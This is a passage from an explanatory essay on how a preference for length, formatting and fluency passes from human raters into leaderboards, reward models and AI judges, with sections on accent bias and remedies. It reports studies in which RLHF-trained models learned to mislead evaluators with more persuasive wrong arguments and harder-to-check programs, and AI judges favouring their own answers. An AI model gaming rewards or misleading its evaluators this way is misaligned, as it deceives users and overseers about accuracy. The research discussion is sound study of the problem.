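| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | How often would an AI judge prefer the model to the baseline if their answers were equally long? |
| AdapAlpaca | How often does an AI judge prefer the model to a reference answer of similar length? |
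| SEAL Showdown | Whose answers would users prefer if length, formatting and loading time were equal? |

Every estimate in this table except the first and fourth depends on whether the regression correctly estimates the effect of style. None of the five directly measures whether the models' answers are correct.

Analysts can't decide from the statistics alone which features to adjust for. Arena's co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos told Latent Space that the same method could adjust for a model's cost or size. Few people would call a low price a bias, but an analyst who wants to compare models at equal cost has good reason to adjust for price.

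One argument against adjusting rankings for style is that clear presentation is part of what users want. A recipe with numbered steps is more useful in a kitchen than the same recipe in one long paragraph, so a voter has good reason to prefer it. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use may learn more from the unadjusted ranking, because they will receive its answers with their usual length and layout. Arena now says that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", but it is more concerned that an attractive answer may hide errors.

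In July 2026, Arena therefore introduced a ranking that measures errors directly. It extracts the claims in each answer that can be checked on the web, and AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality, by a margin that depends on the difference between the two averages. These results count for a quarter of the combined score, and human votes count for the rest. Users have to switch this ranking on (Arena, *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026).

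Arena checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text contests and judged 87 percent of the claims true. Models that voters liked more were only slightly more factual. As Arena gave factuality more weight in the ranking, most of the models that voters had ranked highest lost points, while OpenAI and Grok models rose or held steady. These results fit the worry that voters miss errors, but voters may also have noticed some errors and still found the answer more useful.

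Measuring errors is better than using style as a stand-in for them, because a model isn't penalised for long, well-organised answers that are true. But the average accuracy of an answer's claims doesn't measure how much the answer contains. An answer with one trivial true claim would score higher than one with nine true claims out of ten, even if the second were far more helpful. A model could avoid all factual errors by refusing to answer, which is why Arena still gives most of the weight to human votes.

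## How a preference for style passes into reward models and AI judges

A slight preference for lists or bold text does little harm in a single vote, but training can magnify it. Suppose raters choose answers with lists a little more often than those answers deserve. A reward model trained on their choices can use lists to predict which answer they will prefer, because a list is easy to detect, while checking a claim takes knowledge the model may lack. It therefore scores answers with lists slightly higher. Training then pushes the AI system towards answers that score well, so it writes more lists. When developers next collect comparisons, more of the pairs have lists in both answers, so raters have fewer chances to show when they prefer plain text.

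### How selection magnifies a slight bias

Suppose an AI system answers correctly half the time, and 20 percent of both its correct and its incorrect answers contain a list (all numbers here are invented). A reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 points for a list. For each question, the developer draws four answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The developer then trains the system until its answers resemble the ones kept, and repeats the process.

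| | Correct answers | Answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 20% |
| After one round | 94% | 38% |
| After two rounds | over 99.9% | 81% |
| After three rounds | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

In the first round, the chance that at least one of the four answers is correct and has a list is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. The other 4 percentage points come from questions where all four answers are wrong and at least one has a list. The bonus for lists only breaks ties between two right answers or two wrong ones, so a bonus of 0.01 would have the same effect. Once nearly every answer is correct, the only difference left to select on is whether an answer has a list.

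If the reward model could not tell right answers from wrong ones, lists would rise to 59 percent of answers after one round, and the share of correct answers would stay at 50 percent.

Developers usually restrain training by penalising the system for moving away from its original behaviour. They maximise:

average reward − η × divergence from the original system

Here η sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward / η) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a list adds *b* points to the reward, the odds of a list rise by a factor of exp(b / η). With b = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the share of answers with lists rises from 20 to about 40 percent. With η = 0.02, it rises to 97 percent. Correctness earns ten times as many points, and the share of correct answers is already above 99.9 percent at η = 0.1. Weakening the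 penalty further therefore adds lists but barely changes correctness.

### Which formats raters and reward models favour

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced such biases from preference data to trained systems. They first counted how often certain formats appeared in preferred and rejected answers, using about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and about 208,000 GPT-4 choices from AlpacaEval.

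| | Human votes: preferred / rejected | GPT-4's choices: preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 / 160 | 298 / 200 |
| Bold text | 7.6% / 4.5% | 32.1% / 9.3% |
| Lists | 38.8% / 31.7% | 57.2% / 43.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% / 15.8% | 21.9% / 18.8% |
| Emojis | 0.07% / 0.62% | 1.6% / 1.0% |

Human voters preferred the answer with a list about 55 percent of the time. This signal is weak, but a reward model can learn it from the formatting alone. GPT-4's preferences were stronger, especially for bold text, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. But the two columns come from different sets of answers. Stronger AI models may also use more formatting, so we can't conclude from these counts that the formatting won the votes.

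The researchers therefore had GPT-4 Turbo and four openly available preference models compare answers with and without each format, using 200 answers per format. The table shows how often the answer with the format won, counting a tie as half a win. "Affirmative" means an opening such as "Sure".

| | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% | 89% |
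| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% | 78% | 75% | 85% |
| Pairwise model | 97% | 94% | 71% | 64% | 85% | 48% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% | 60% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% | 29% |

All five strongly favoured bold text but differed on everything else. FsfairX penalised emojis, which were also slightly rarer among the preferred answers in its training data. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities of an answer separately, was nearly neutral on lists and emojis. Bold text can make an answer easier to scan, but an emoji or a "Sure" does little to make it easier to understand, so most of these preferences have little to do with ease of processing.

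A preference for style does the most harm when it leads a reward model to choose a wrong answer over a right one. RM-Bench, a test that Yantao Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives reward models pairs of answers, one of which contains a subtle error. Each answer comes in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, leading reward models of the time picked the right answer only 46.6 percent of the time on average, slightly worse than guessing. Newer reward models have scored above 90 percent on the benchmark as a whole, so reward models can learn to discount style, at least on this kind of test.

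### How little biased data it takes

To see how a reward model acquires a bias, Zhang and colleagues deleted from a preference dataset every pair in which either answer contained one of the formats, leaving 71,600 pairs. They then added a few pairs in which the answer with bold text or a list was always preferred, and trained reward models on the mixture.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold answer wins | List answer wins |
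|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Adding about 100 pairs biased towards lists, roughly 1 percent of the data, was enough to turn a reward model that was neutral on lists into one that favoured them 71.5 percent of the time. These percentages overstate how fragile reward models are, because the other 99 percent of the data contained no lists and so could not counter the added pairs. In ordinary preference data, raters sometimes reject answers with lists, so a hundred biased pairs would probably matter much less.

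The reward model also slightly favoured bold text when its training data contained none. This preference may have come from the language model on which the researchers built the reward model. Deleting formatted answers from preference data therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral reward model.

The researchers then used these reward models to choose among up to 256 answers from a small version of Llama 3. With the reward model biased towards both formats, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent as the number of candidates grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. These increases are far smaller than in the invented example, probably because real answers rarely tie, so other differences in score often outweigh the small bonus for a list.

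Training on the reward models' choices also increased formatting, even with the reward model that was trained on no biased pairs. Repeated rounds of training increased it further. In one test, the researchers split the prompts into three batches and, after each batch, had the updated system write new answers for the reward model to compare. After the first batch, the system was about as biased as one trained on all three batches at once, so more data of the same kind did not add to the bias. The bias kept growing in later rounds because the system could keep producing new answers that exploited the reward model's preference.

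*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same path for a different bias, the tendency to agree uncritically with users. It gives conditions under which preference data biases the reward and the biased reward then changes the system's behaviour.

### When training raises approval but not accuracy

More lists would be a minor problem if answers also became more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a small language model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten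 minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
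|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after training, since they still used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs. When the researchers trained on correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

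Fluency could have played a part in the reading results. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less and used invented evidence that sounded more plausible, and a coherent argument is easier to follow. In the programming task, however, wrong answers benefited because the programs became harder to read. They had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators could not easily find the mistakes and fell back on simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

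Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since cast doubt on the study in a re-analysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the study's code had cut the passages to a small fraction of their length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it, much like the reward model in the invented example that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

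Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the Arena-based reward, but used the newer Llama 3.1, let it reason step by step, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must therefore also have made some difference, although Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, so nobody knows how far the false-positive rates would change.

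*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* appeared with a response in which the original authors said that many companies also shorten texts to save computing power. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. This makes the original study useful as a test of training without proper checking, but not as evidence that ordinary training usually misleads people.

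*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language can rise together. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80 percent of its answers received the top rating, an increase of 48 percent. In a simulated marketplace, its answers contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. Evaluators may have liked other improvements, so the rise in ratings does not show that they liked the misleading language.

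### Perplexity as a counterpart to fluency

AI judges have no known feeling of ease, but researchers can measure how predictable they find a text. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the text before it)

A text has a perplexity of 2 if a language model gives every token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives every token a probability of one quarter. Lower values mean the model predicted the text better. Low perplexity resembles the familiarity that makes statements easier for people to process, but it measures prediction, and calling it machine fluency is only an analogy.

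Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used perplexity to explain why AI judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they had preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they had preferred the other answer. The researchers also found that most of six small open models from 2023 favoured text with low perplexity, four of them more strongly than people did. Whether the judge had written the text itself made little difference for most of the six, which suggests that they favoured familiar text in general.

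Wataoka and colleagues could not test the explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because they could not calculate perplexity for it. Perplexity may also be related to quality, since a garbled answer is hard to predict and a judge has good reason to reject it.

A study of newer models supports part of the explanation. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers by other models. Answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from judges in other families. Text from a judge's own family was also much easier for it to predict, with a typical perplexity of about 2, against 4 for other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the same-family effect by 61 percent. The researchers measured perplexity only on the first 400 characters of each answer, and they caution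 that the result doesn't show that predictability caused the preference.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that mark whether an answer meets specific requirements. Some requirements could be checked objectively, such as whether a text avoids commas or a program passes a test. The researchers divided how often each judge passed its own failures by how often it passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming tests, GPT-5 passed 38 percent of its own failures and 1.9 percent of unrelated models', a ratio of about 20.

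If familiarity explained self-preference, the ratio would fall to 1 when a judge's own answers and other models' answers were equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues tested this with nine open models, grouping answers by perplexity. The ratios for the lowest-perplexity group follow.

| Benchmark | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
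| HealthBench (medical advice) | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

Self-preference remained substantial only in programming. It was very small for medical advice, and there was no sign of it for instructions. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own answers to be informative, and answers within a group could still differ in perplexity. This test also left out GPT-5. So familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference, but it could still be an important part of the explanation.

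Recognition may matter too. The ratio was 1.88 when the open judges identified a program as their own and 0.72 when they failed to. But a judge may recognise its own writing because the text is familiar, so recognition and familiarity are hard to separate.

### Where human and AI judges differ

Developers often check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, modelled the differences between them:

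AI judge's score = β × human score + γ · features

The weights γ show how much more or less the judge rewards each feature than people do. On about 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions, all six AI judges gave less credit than people did for length and for creative or engaging writing, and more for bold text. The weights for length ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The data are observational. The gaps were not statistically significant for technical questions, though that sample was smaller.

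The negative weight for length only partly conflicts with GPT-4's strong preference for long answers on AlpacaEval, because γ measures how the judge's preference differs from people's. A judge can favour long answers and still have a negative weight if people favour them even more. But AlpacaEval's length correction had suggested that the judge favoured length more than people did, while Maia Polo and colleagues found a negative weight for AlpacaEval's judge too. They attribute the disagreement to method, since they compared verdicts on individual answers and the AlpacaEval study compared overall rankings of models.

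### Why agreement does not rule out a shared bias

If people and an AI judge overvalue bold text equally, the weight γ for bold text is zero and doesn't reveal the bias they share. Rating judges by how often they agree with people can even favour the more biased judge. For example, in 100 pairs of answers, the better answer might look better in 60 pairs and worse in 40. If people always choose the answer that looks better, an AI judge that does the same will agree with them every time but be right only 60 times. A judge that always picks the better answer will seem worse, because it will agree with people only 60 times.

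AI judges could easily pick up people's preference for style, because developers train many of them on human preferences. Averaging several judges' scores doesn't solve the problem if the judges make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at requirements that every model's answer had failed, so any agreement between judges beyond chance had to come from shared errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, five judges from different families scored 0.31 on instructions and 0.15 on programming. A majority vote among the five reduced GPT-5's self-preference ratio on programming from about 20 to 4, but did not remove the self-preference.

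Testing for a shared bias requires a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. In 2024, Benjamin Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench, which combines existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety. They found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with results on these tests, and that the judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy or safety.

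## Corrections for people who judge speakers and texts

In the invented example for the rating model, answer B beat the better answer A by one point because B was easier to process. The answers would have tied if the difference in fluency had been half as large, if the rater had given fluency half the weight (*b*), or if the rater had given quality twice the weight (*a*). Real remedies change roughly the same three things. Better microphones and subtitles make a speaker easier to follow. Warnings and practice change how the listener responds to difficulty. Changes to the judging procedure keep the voice out of the judgment or give the rater more evidence of quality.

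### Better sound and accurate subtitles

Speakers don't need a studio, since Schütze and colleagues found that only noticeably bad sound lowered ratings. Listeners can improve the sound too, perhaps by wearing headphones. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments* (Rovetti, Sumantry and Russo, 2023), 112 students wrote down sentences mixed with white noise. Those who wore headphones got about 10 to 12 percentage points more of the key words right than those who used loudspeakers. The students used their own equipment, though, so something else, such as a quieter room, may explain part of the difference.

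Subtitles can make accented speech easier to follow. In *Extending the fluency principle*, Dragojevic (2019) played people a recording of a speaker with a Mandarin accent. In two experiments, listeners who saw subtitles found the speech easier to process, felt better while listening and judged the speaker more favourably. In a third, listeners who already knew the content of the message showed the same pattern. These results support the fluency account because everyone heard the same voice, but they concern opinions of the speaker rather than belief in what the speaker said.

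In an experiment with Korean speakers of English, subtitles made the speech easier to understand but did not improve listeners' opinions of the speakers. In a follow-up, each listener heard speech both with and without subtitles. The results suggested that listeners lower their opinion of a speaker when subtitles disappear more readily than they raise it when subtitles appear.

Automatic subtitles also contain mistakes. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 Americans one-minute clips of talks by Indian entrepreneurs. Each person saw one clip with accurate subtitles and one with Google Meet's subtitles, which got roughly three words in ten wrong. The researchers also used AI to give each speaker either an Indian or an American accent. The table shows average ratings out of 5.

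| | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, Indian accent | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Speaker, American accent | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Content, Indian accent | 4.21 | 3.87 |
| Content, American accent | 4.26 | 3.80 |

Kadoma and colleagues found that viewers thought speakers were less knowledgeable when the subtitles had errors, although the speakers had not written them. An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues found no such effect, but it compared different speakers, whereas Kadoma and colleagues kept the speaker's appearance constant. The errors did not hurt speakers with one accent more than speakers with the other. But speech recognition makes more errors with some accents and dialects, so faulty subtitles may do the most harm to the speakers who most need accurate ones. Kadoma and colleagues had no group without subtitles, so their experiment can't show whether faulty subtitles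 are worse than none.

Subtitles may also teach listeners to understand an accent. Mitterer and McQueen (2009), in *Foreign Subtitles Help but Native-Language Subtitles Harm Foreign Speech Perception*, showed Dutch people videos in Scottish or Australian English. Those who had seen English subtitles were later better at repeating new phrases spoken in the accent, while those who had seen Dutch subtitles were worse. Unlike Dutch subtitles, English ones show which words the unfamiliar sounds stand for. The benefit was small in *Maintaining information about speech input during accent adaptation*, an experiment on foreign-accented speech, where transcription accuracy was 49 percent with subtitles and 45 percent without.

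### Software that changes accents

Some companies change the accent itself. Telus Digital, which runs call centres for the Canadian telecommunications company Telus, uses software that makes its agents abroad sound more North American or British in real time. In *Accentism for profit?*, the linguists Babel and Cardoso (2026) call this demeaning and manipulative. Telus says that some customers struggle with heavy accents, but Babel and Cardoso reply that the strength of an accent is a poor guide to how well people understand it. They add that there is no public sign that Telus uses the software on agents with Québécois or Newfoundland accents.

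They also object that the software places the burden on the wrong person. If other people understand an agent, they argue, the difficulty probably lies with the listener, who could overcome it by hearing the accent more often. *Beyond the Front Yard* (2024) makes the related argument that such technology treats the speech of racial minorities as deficient. These objections are strongest when an employer imposes the software and weaker when an expert chooses to use it for a television interview, although other experts might then feel pressure to do the same.

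A hiring experiment gives some idea of what removing an accent could achieve. In *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs*, Taveras, Tonguc and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,472 people in the United States to act as employers. The employers read short profiles of real workers and heard an AI voice describe each worker's taste in drinks and desserts. The voice kept the worker's accent for some employers and had a standard American accent for others. The employers then guessed each worker's score on a 15-question test.

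When employers could hear the accents, they expected accented workers to score 0.33 points lower than other workers in mathematics and 0.66 points lower in verbal reasoning. These gaps did not match the workers' actual scores. Employers expected a gap in mathematics even though the researchers had told them that the test required little English. Hiding an accent could therefore prevent some mistaken judgments, but the expected gaps were only 5 to 7 percent of the average score.

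Altering an accent slightly may not help. In the subtitle experiment by Kadoma and colleagues, the AI-generated American accent did not raise ratings, but the voices may not have sounded fully American. Stronger conversion can make speech less clear. *AccentCanvas* (2026) describes a system that matched a requested accent better than rival systems. When it added a foreign accent to native speech, a speech recogniser got 17.1 percent of the words wrong, compared with 5.8 and 6.5 percent for speech from two rival systems. Some of that difference may reflect the recogniser's trouble with accents.

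The software could also backfire if the voice sounds artificial. Call-centre agents have noticed that customers become abusive when an accent seems fake, according to Babel and Cardoso. In Barnstone's replication, a computer voice hurt job applicants far more than tinny sound did.

### Warning the listener

A warning is easy to give, but it doesn't always work. In *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, people watched four short interviews for a job as a legal secretary. Two had frozen frames, a poor picture and background static, though every word was audible. In the second experiment, the researchers told the 96 viewers that research had found that video and audio quality affect assessments, and asked them not to let it bias them "for or against any of the candidates".

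These viewers still preferred the candidates with good picture and sound (d = 0.47). The effect was 0.42 among the 97 viewers in the first experiment, who got no warning, and 0.44 across both experiments. Although d was higher with the warning, the gap on the ten-point scale was slightly smaller (0.56 points, compared with 0.60 without it), so the warning did not make matters worse. The comparison is rough because the two groups took part in separate experiments, and it could have missed a modest benefit.

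The viewers also had to press a button whenever it appeared on the screen, which may have left them less attention for correcting their judgments. Or they may have thought no correction was needed, because a candidate who had not tested the connection seemed unprepared.

A warning about accents worked better. In Accent Bias Britain's *Reducing bias through training*, 480 people in Britain rated candidates for a job at a law firm. The candidates spoke with either Received Pronunciation, a prestigious southern accent, or one of two less prestigious accents from London and the south-east. Raters who first read a short text about accent bias rated the accents more similarly than a group that read nothing. The project's summary gives no effect sizes, so we don't know how much of the bias remained.

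Accent Bias Britain recommends a text telling interviewers that they tend to favour candidates with standard accents. The warning about video quality did not give the direction of the bias. That may explain the different results, but the biases also differed. All the accents were native, so the raters were probably correcting for a stereotype about class rather than for difficulty in understanding. An experiment could test whether stating the direction matters by giving the same warning with and without it.

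Trying to change listeners' attitudes beforehand has been less successful. Reid, Trofimovich and O'Brien reported in 2019 that favourable or unfavourable comments about non-native speakers changed how people rated their speech. DeSalvo and Wiener tried the same approach online with 189 native speakers of English and found no change in ratings.

### Why people correct too little or too much

To correct a biased judgment, people need to know the direction and size of the bias. Suppose a bad connection lowers a candidate's rating by 0.6 points, as it did for the unwarned viewers. Adding 0.6 points removes the bias. Adding 0.2 leaves the rating 0.4 too low, and adding 1.5 makes it 0.9 too high, a bigger error than the original. Someone who thinks they have been too generous and subtracts 0.6 doubles the bias.

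It is hard for viewers to know how much a bad connection changed their rating, because each sees only one version of an interview. Researchers can estimate the average effect by showing the good version to some people and the bad version to others, but that average may not fit any individual viewer. If bad sound lowers a candidate's rating by 1.2 points with half the viewers and has no effect on the rest, adding 0.6 points to every rating is wrong for everyone, although the errors cancel out across the group.

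This helps explain why people can correct too little or too much. Lev-Ari and Keysar's warned listeners seemed to correct for mild accents but not for heavy ones, while Oppenheimer's readers overcorrected for text that was obviously printed with low toner. An organiser with many ratings is better placed to correct, because they can estimate the effect from the data and adjust for it statistically, as is done on AI leaderboards.

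People could instead ignore the feeling of difficulty, which wouldn't require knowing the size of the bias. But they would then stop penalising speakers for confused arguments as well as for bad microphones.

### Practice with an accent

Practice with an accent could reduce the difficulty until there is nothing left to correct. In an experiment by Rovetti and colleagues, students heard 31 sentences from a native English speaker and 31 from a speaker with a Mandarin accent. After each sentence, they rated how hard they had worked to understand it. Students who heard the accented speaker second were already used to the task. They reported more effort at first, but their ratings fell to the level for native speech within about ten sentences.

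The speakers' competence ratings rose by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation over the 31 sentences. Better understanding and lower effort each statistically accounted for the rise. But ratings of warmth and of willingness to spend time with the speaker did not clearly improve, and differences in understanding and effort explained only about 2 to 7 percent of the variation in the three ratings.

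The result is limited evidence that practice reduces accent bias. Competence ratings rose about equally for both speakers, so practice did not narrow the gap between them. That gap was small, with the native speaker averaging 71.7 out of 100 for competence and the accented speaker 70.8. There was also only one speaker per accent, so the students may have just warmed to those two voices. In the close replication by Barlow and colleagues, practice also did not make accented statements more believable.

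### Judging without the voice

Reading a transcript before hearing the speaker lets a judge form an opinion of the content before accent or sound quality can affect it. ANU's *Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women* recommends hiring without hearing candidates' accents. In the study, 153 Australians rated 30 speakers and judged women with non-Anglo accents the least employable. This is a reason to hide accents, but the study didn't test whether hiding them improves decisions. Hiding candidates' voices is also unsuitable if the job requires clear speech.

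A transcript removes only some sources of disfluency. A verbatim transcript still includes hesitations and broken sentences, and one with recognition errors could hurt the speaker, as faulty subtitles did. Mock jurors trusted a witness less when the audio had an echo, even when they had understood the testimony. Courts might therefore have to use a transcript instead of the recording, because handing one out afterwards would give many jurors facts they already had.

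### Fixed criteria and accountability

Scoring fixed criteria before giving an overall verdict should make raters look for evidence of each quality, but Hosking and colleagues found that an overall impression can still affect every score. In the British experiment, some raters committed to objective criteria, and others learned they would have to justify their decisions. Both measures helped only for certain raters or certain candidates, which made them less consistent than the simple warning.

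Evidence from workplaces is mixed too. The Equality Action Center (2025) describes a company that gave all candidates the same behavioural questions and trained managers to apply its hiring criteria consistently. The disadvantage for men of colour shrank from 13 percentage points to 6. The company changed several things at once, so the shared questions may not have been responsible. In *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations*, 3,266 managers rated 17,149 employees, and accountability did not detectably narrow the rating gaps between white and minority employees. Both cases concern race, so they provide only indirect evidence about biases caused by accents or bad sound.

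Evidence about performance can help more than a promise to be fair. Taveras and colleagues gave some employers information about a worker's test score. Employers who didn't get this information offered accented workers 3.0 cents less for their mathematics skills and 7.2 cents less for their verbal skills. Among employers who did, the mathematics gap disappeared, but the verbal gap was 10.2 cents, or 16 percent. They may have still treated the accent as evidence of poor English even though they had a better measure.

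### Checking claims and looking things up

Raters of AI answers can split an answer into separate claims and check each one, which keeps a good introduction from hiding a false sentence further down. Splitting is not enough on its own, because people in the trivia experiments judged one short claim at a time and still believed the repeated ones more. It helps only if raters check each claim against something other than their impression of it.

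Raters also need enough time and skill to check answers. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues could test each program, but often relied on simple tests that wrong programs passed. A better procedure might give raters a list of difficult cases to try or, for factual answers, require a source for every claim they mark as true. To test this, researchers could give easy-to-process and hard-to-process versions of the same right and wrong answers to raters with and without access to sources. If checking works, the easy-to-process wrong answers should lose most of their advantage among raters with sources.

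### Which remedies have the best evidence

People are poor at predicting which remedies work. *Misplaced intuitions in interventions to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination* tested six ways to stop people favouring attractive candidates, with 6,292 participants. Two worked, but fewer than 1 percent of 902 other people correctly predicted the results of all six. The list below therefore ranks remedies by their experimental evidence, from strongest to weakest.

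| Remedy | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing very bad sound | Several experiments, some with over 1,000 people | One small replication found no clear effect |
| Correcting faulty subtitles | A preregistered experiment | An earlier experiment found no effect of errors |
| Hiding the accent | A large hiring experiment | It used a substitute voice, not a transcript |
| Adding subtitles to accented speech | Two experiments found better opinions of the speaker | Another found no improvement |
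| Warning people about the bias | Worked for British accents | Failed for video quality |
| Practice with an accent | Reduces listening effort | Little effect on judgments |
| Fixed criteria and accountability | Some benefit in hiring | A large field experiment on accountability found none |
| Checking claims against sources | Mostly indirect | Raters may lack time or skill |
| Live accent-changing software | Mostly technical tests | Unclear whether listeners trust the speaker more |

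The order would change if the remedies were ranked by how much each could improve judgments of truth. Clear sound and correct subtitles help an expert who is wrong as much as one who is right. Checking claims against sources ranks low only because the evidence for it is indirect, but it is the only remedy in the table that gives raters new information about whether a claim is true.

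## Corrections for preference data and reward models

Better rating procedures still leave some preference for style in the data, so researchers have tried to correct for it afterwards. They change the training pairs, the reward model, its scores, or what developers reward. Most of these methods target length and formatting. None of the studies below measured how easy the answers felt to read, so the methods may reduce a fluency effect only where it coincides with a feature they correct.

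### Changing the training pairs

In the preference data that Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used for *RRM*, about 60 percent of the preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones. A reward model could therefore be right about 60 percent of the time by always picking the longer answer. To weaken this shortcut, the researchers added comparisons in which each question appears with its own two answers and those from two other questions, chosen at random. An answer written for the question always beats one from another question, and two answers from other questions count as a tie. A long answer full of bold text may have won its original comparison, but it loses to an answer written for the question when it appears under a different one. Length and bold text then predict the winner less well, and nobody has to list the biases in advance.

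On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, this raised average accuracy from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. Accuracy rose most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5 to 65.6 percent, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6 to 90.6 percent. The new pairs mainly train a reward model to distinguish on-topic answers from off-topic ones. The original pairs stay in the data, so the model could still learn to score the longer answer higher when both are on topic.

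Crome, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also changes the content of answers. An AI model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also places pairs of answers under unrelated questions and labels them as ties. For a tie, training minimises:

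tie loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

Here *d* is the difference between the two rewards. The loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when *d* = 0, and rises to about 1.13 when either answer's reward is two points higher. Training therefore pushes the two rewards together, whatever the answers' length or layout.

Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM, Crome and an ordinary reward model on the same preference data. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, for one of the underlying language models.

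| | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

Crome had the highest average in all six versions of this comparison, but RRM did better on difficult chat questions in three of them. Crome's lead came mostly from safety and reasoning, so it may result more from judging content better than from relying less on style. Some of that ability to judge content probably came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the new answers. When a smaller open model wrote them, Crome's average fell to 85.2 percent.

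### How far reward models and people diverge

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features of answers on 100 questions each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote that version to have less. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other because any side effects of rewriting would affect both. Four reward models scored each pair, and three people judged it. For vagueness, those three people were the researchers.

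The researchers then retrained the reward models on pairs in which neither answer originally had the feature. They used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer and trained the models to keep preferring the other answer. The last column shows how retraining changed the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with most people.

| Feature | Reward models chose the version with more of it | People chose it | Change in disagreement, in points (95% interval) |
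|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60% | 34% | −3 (−18 to 11) |
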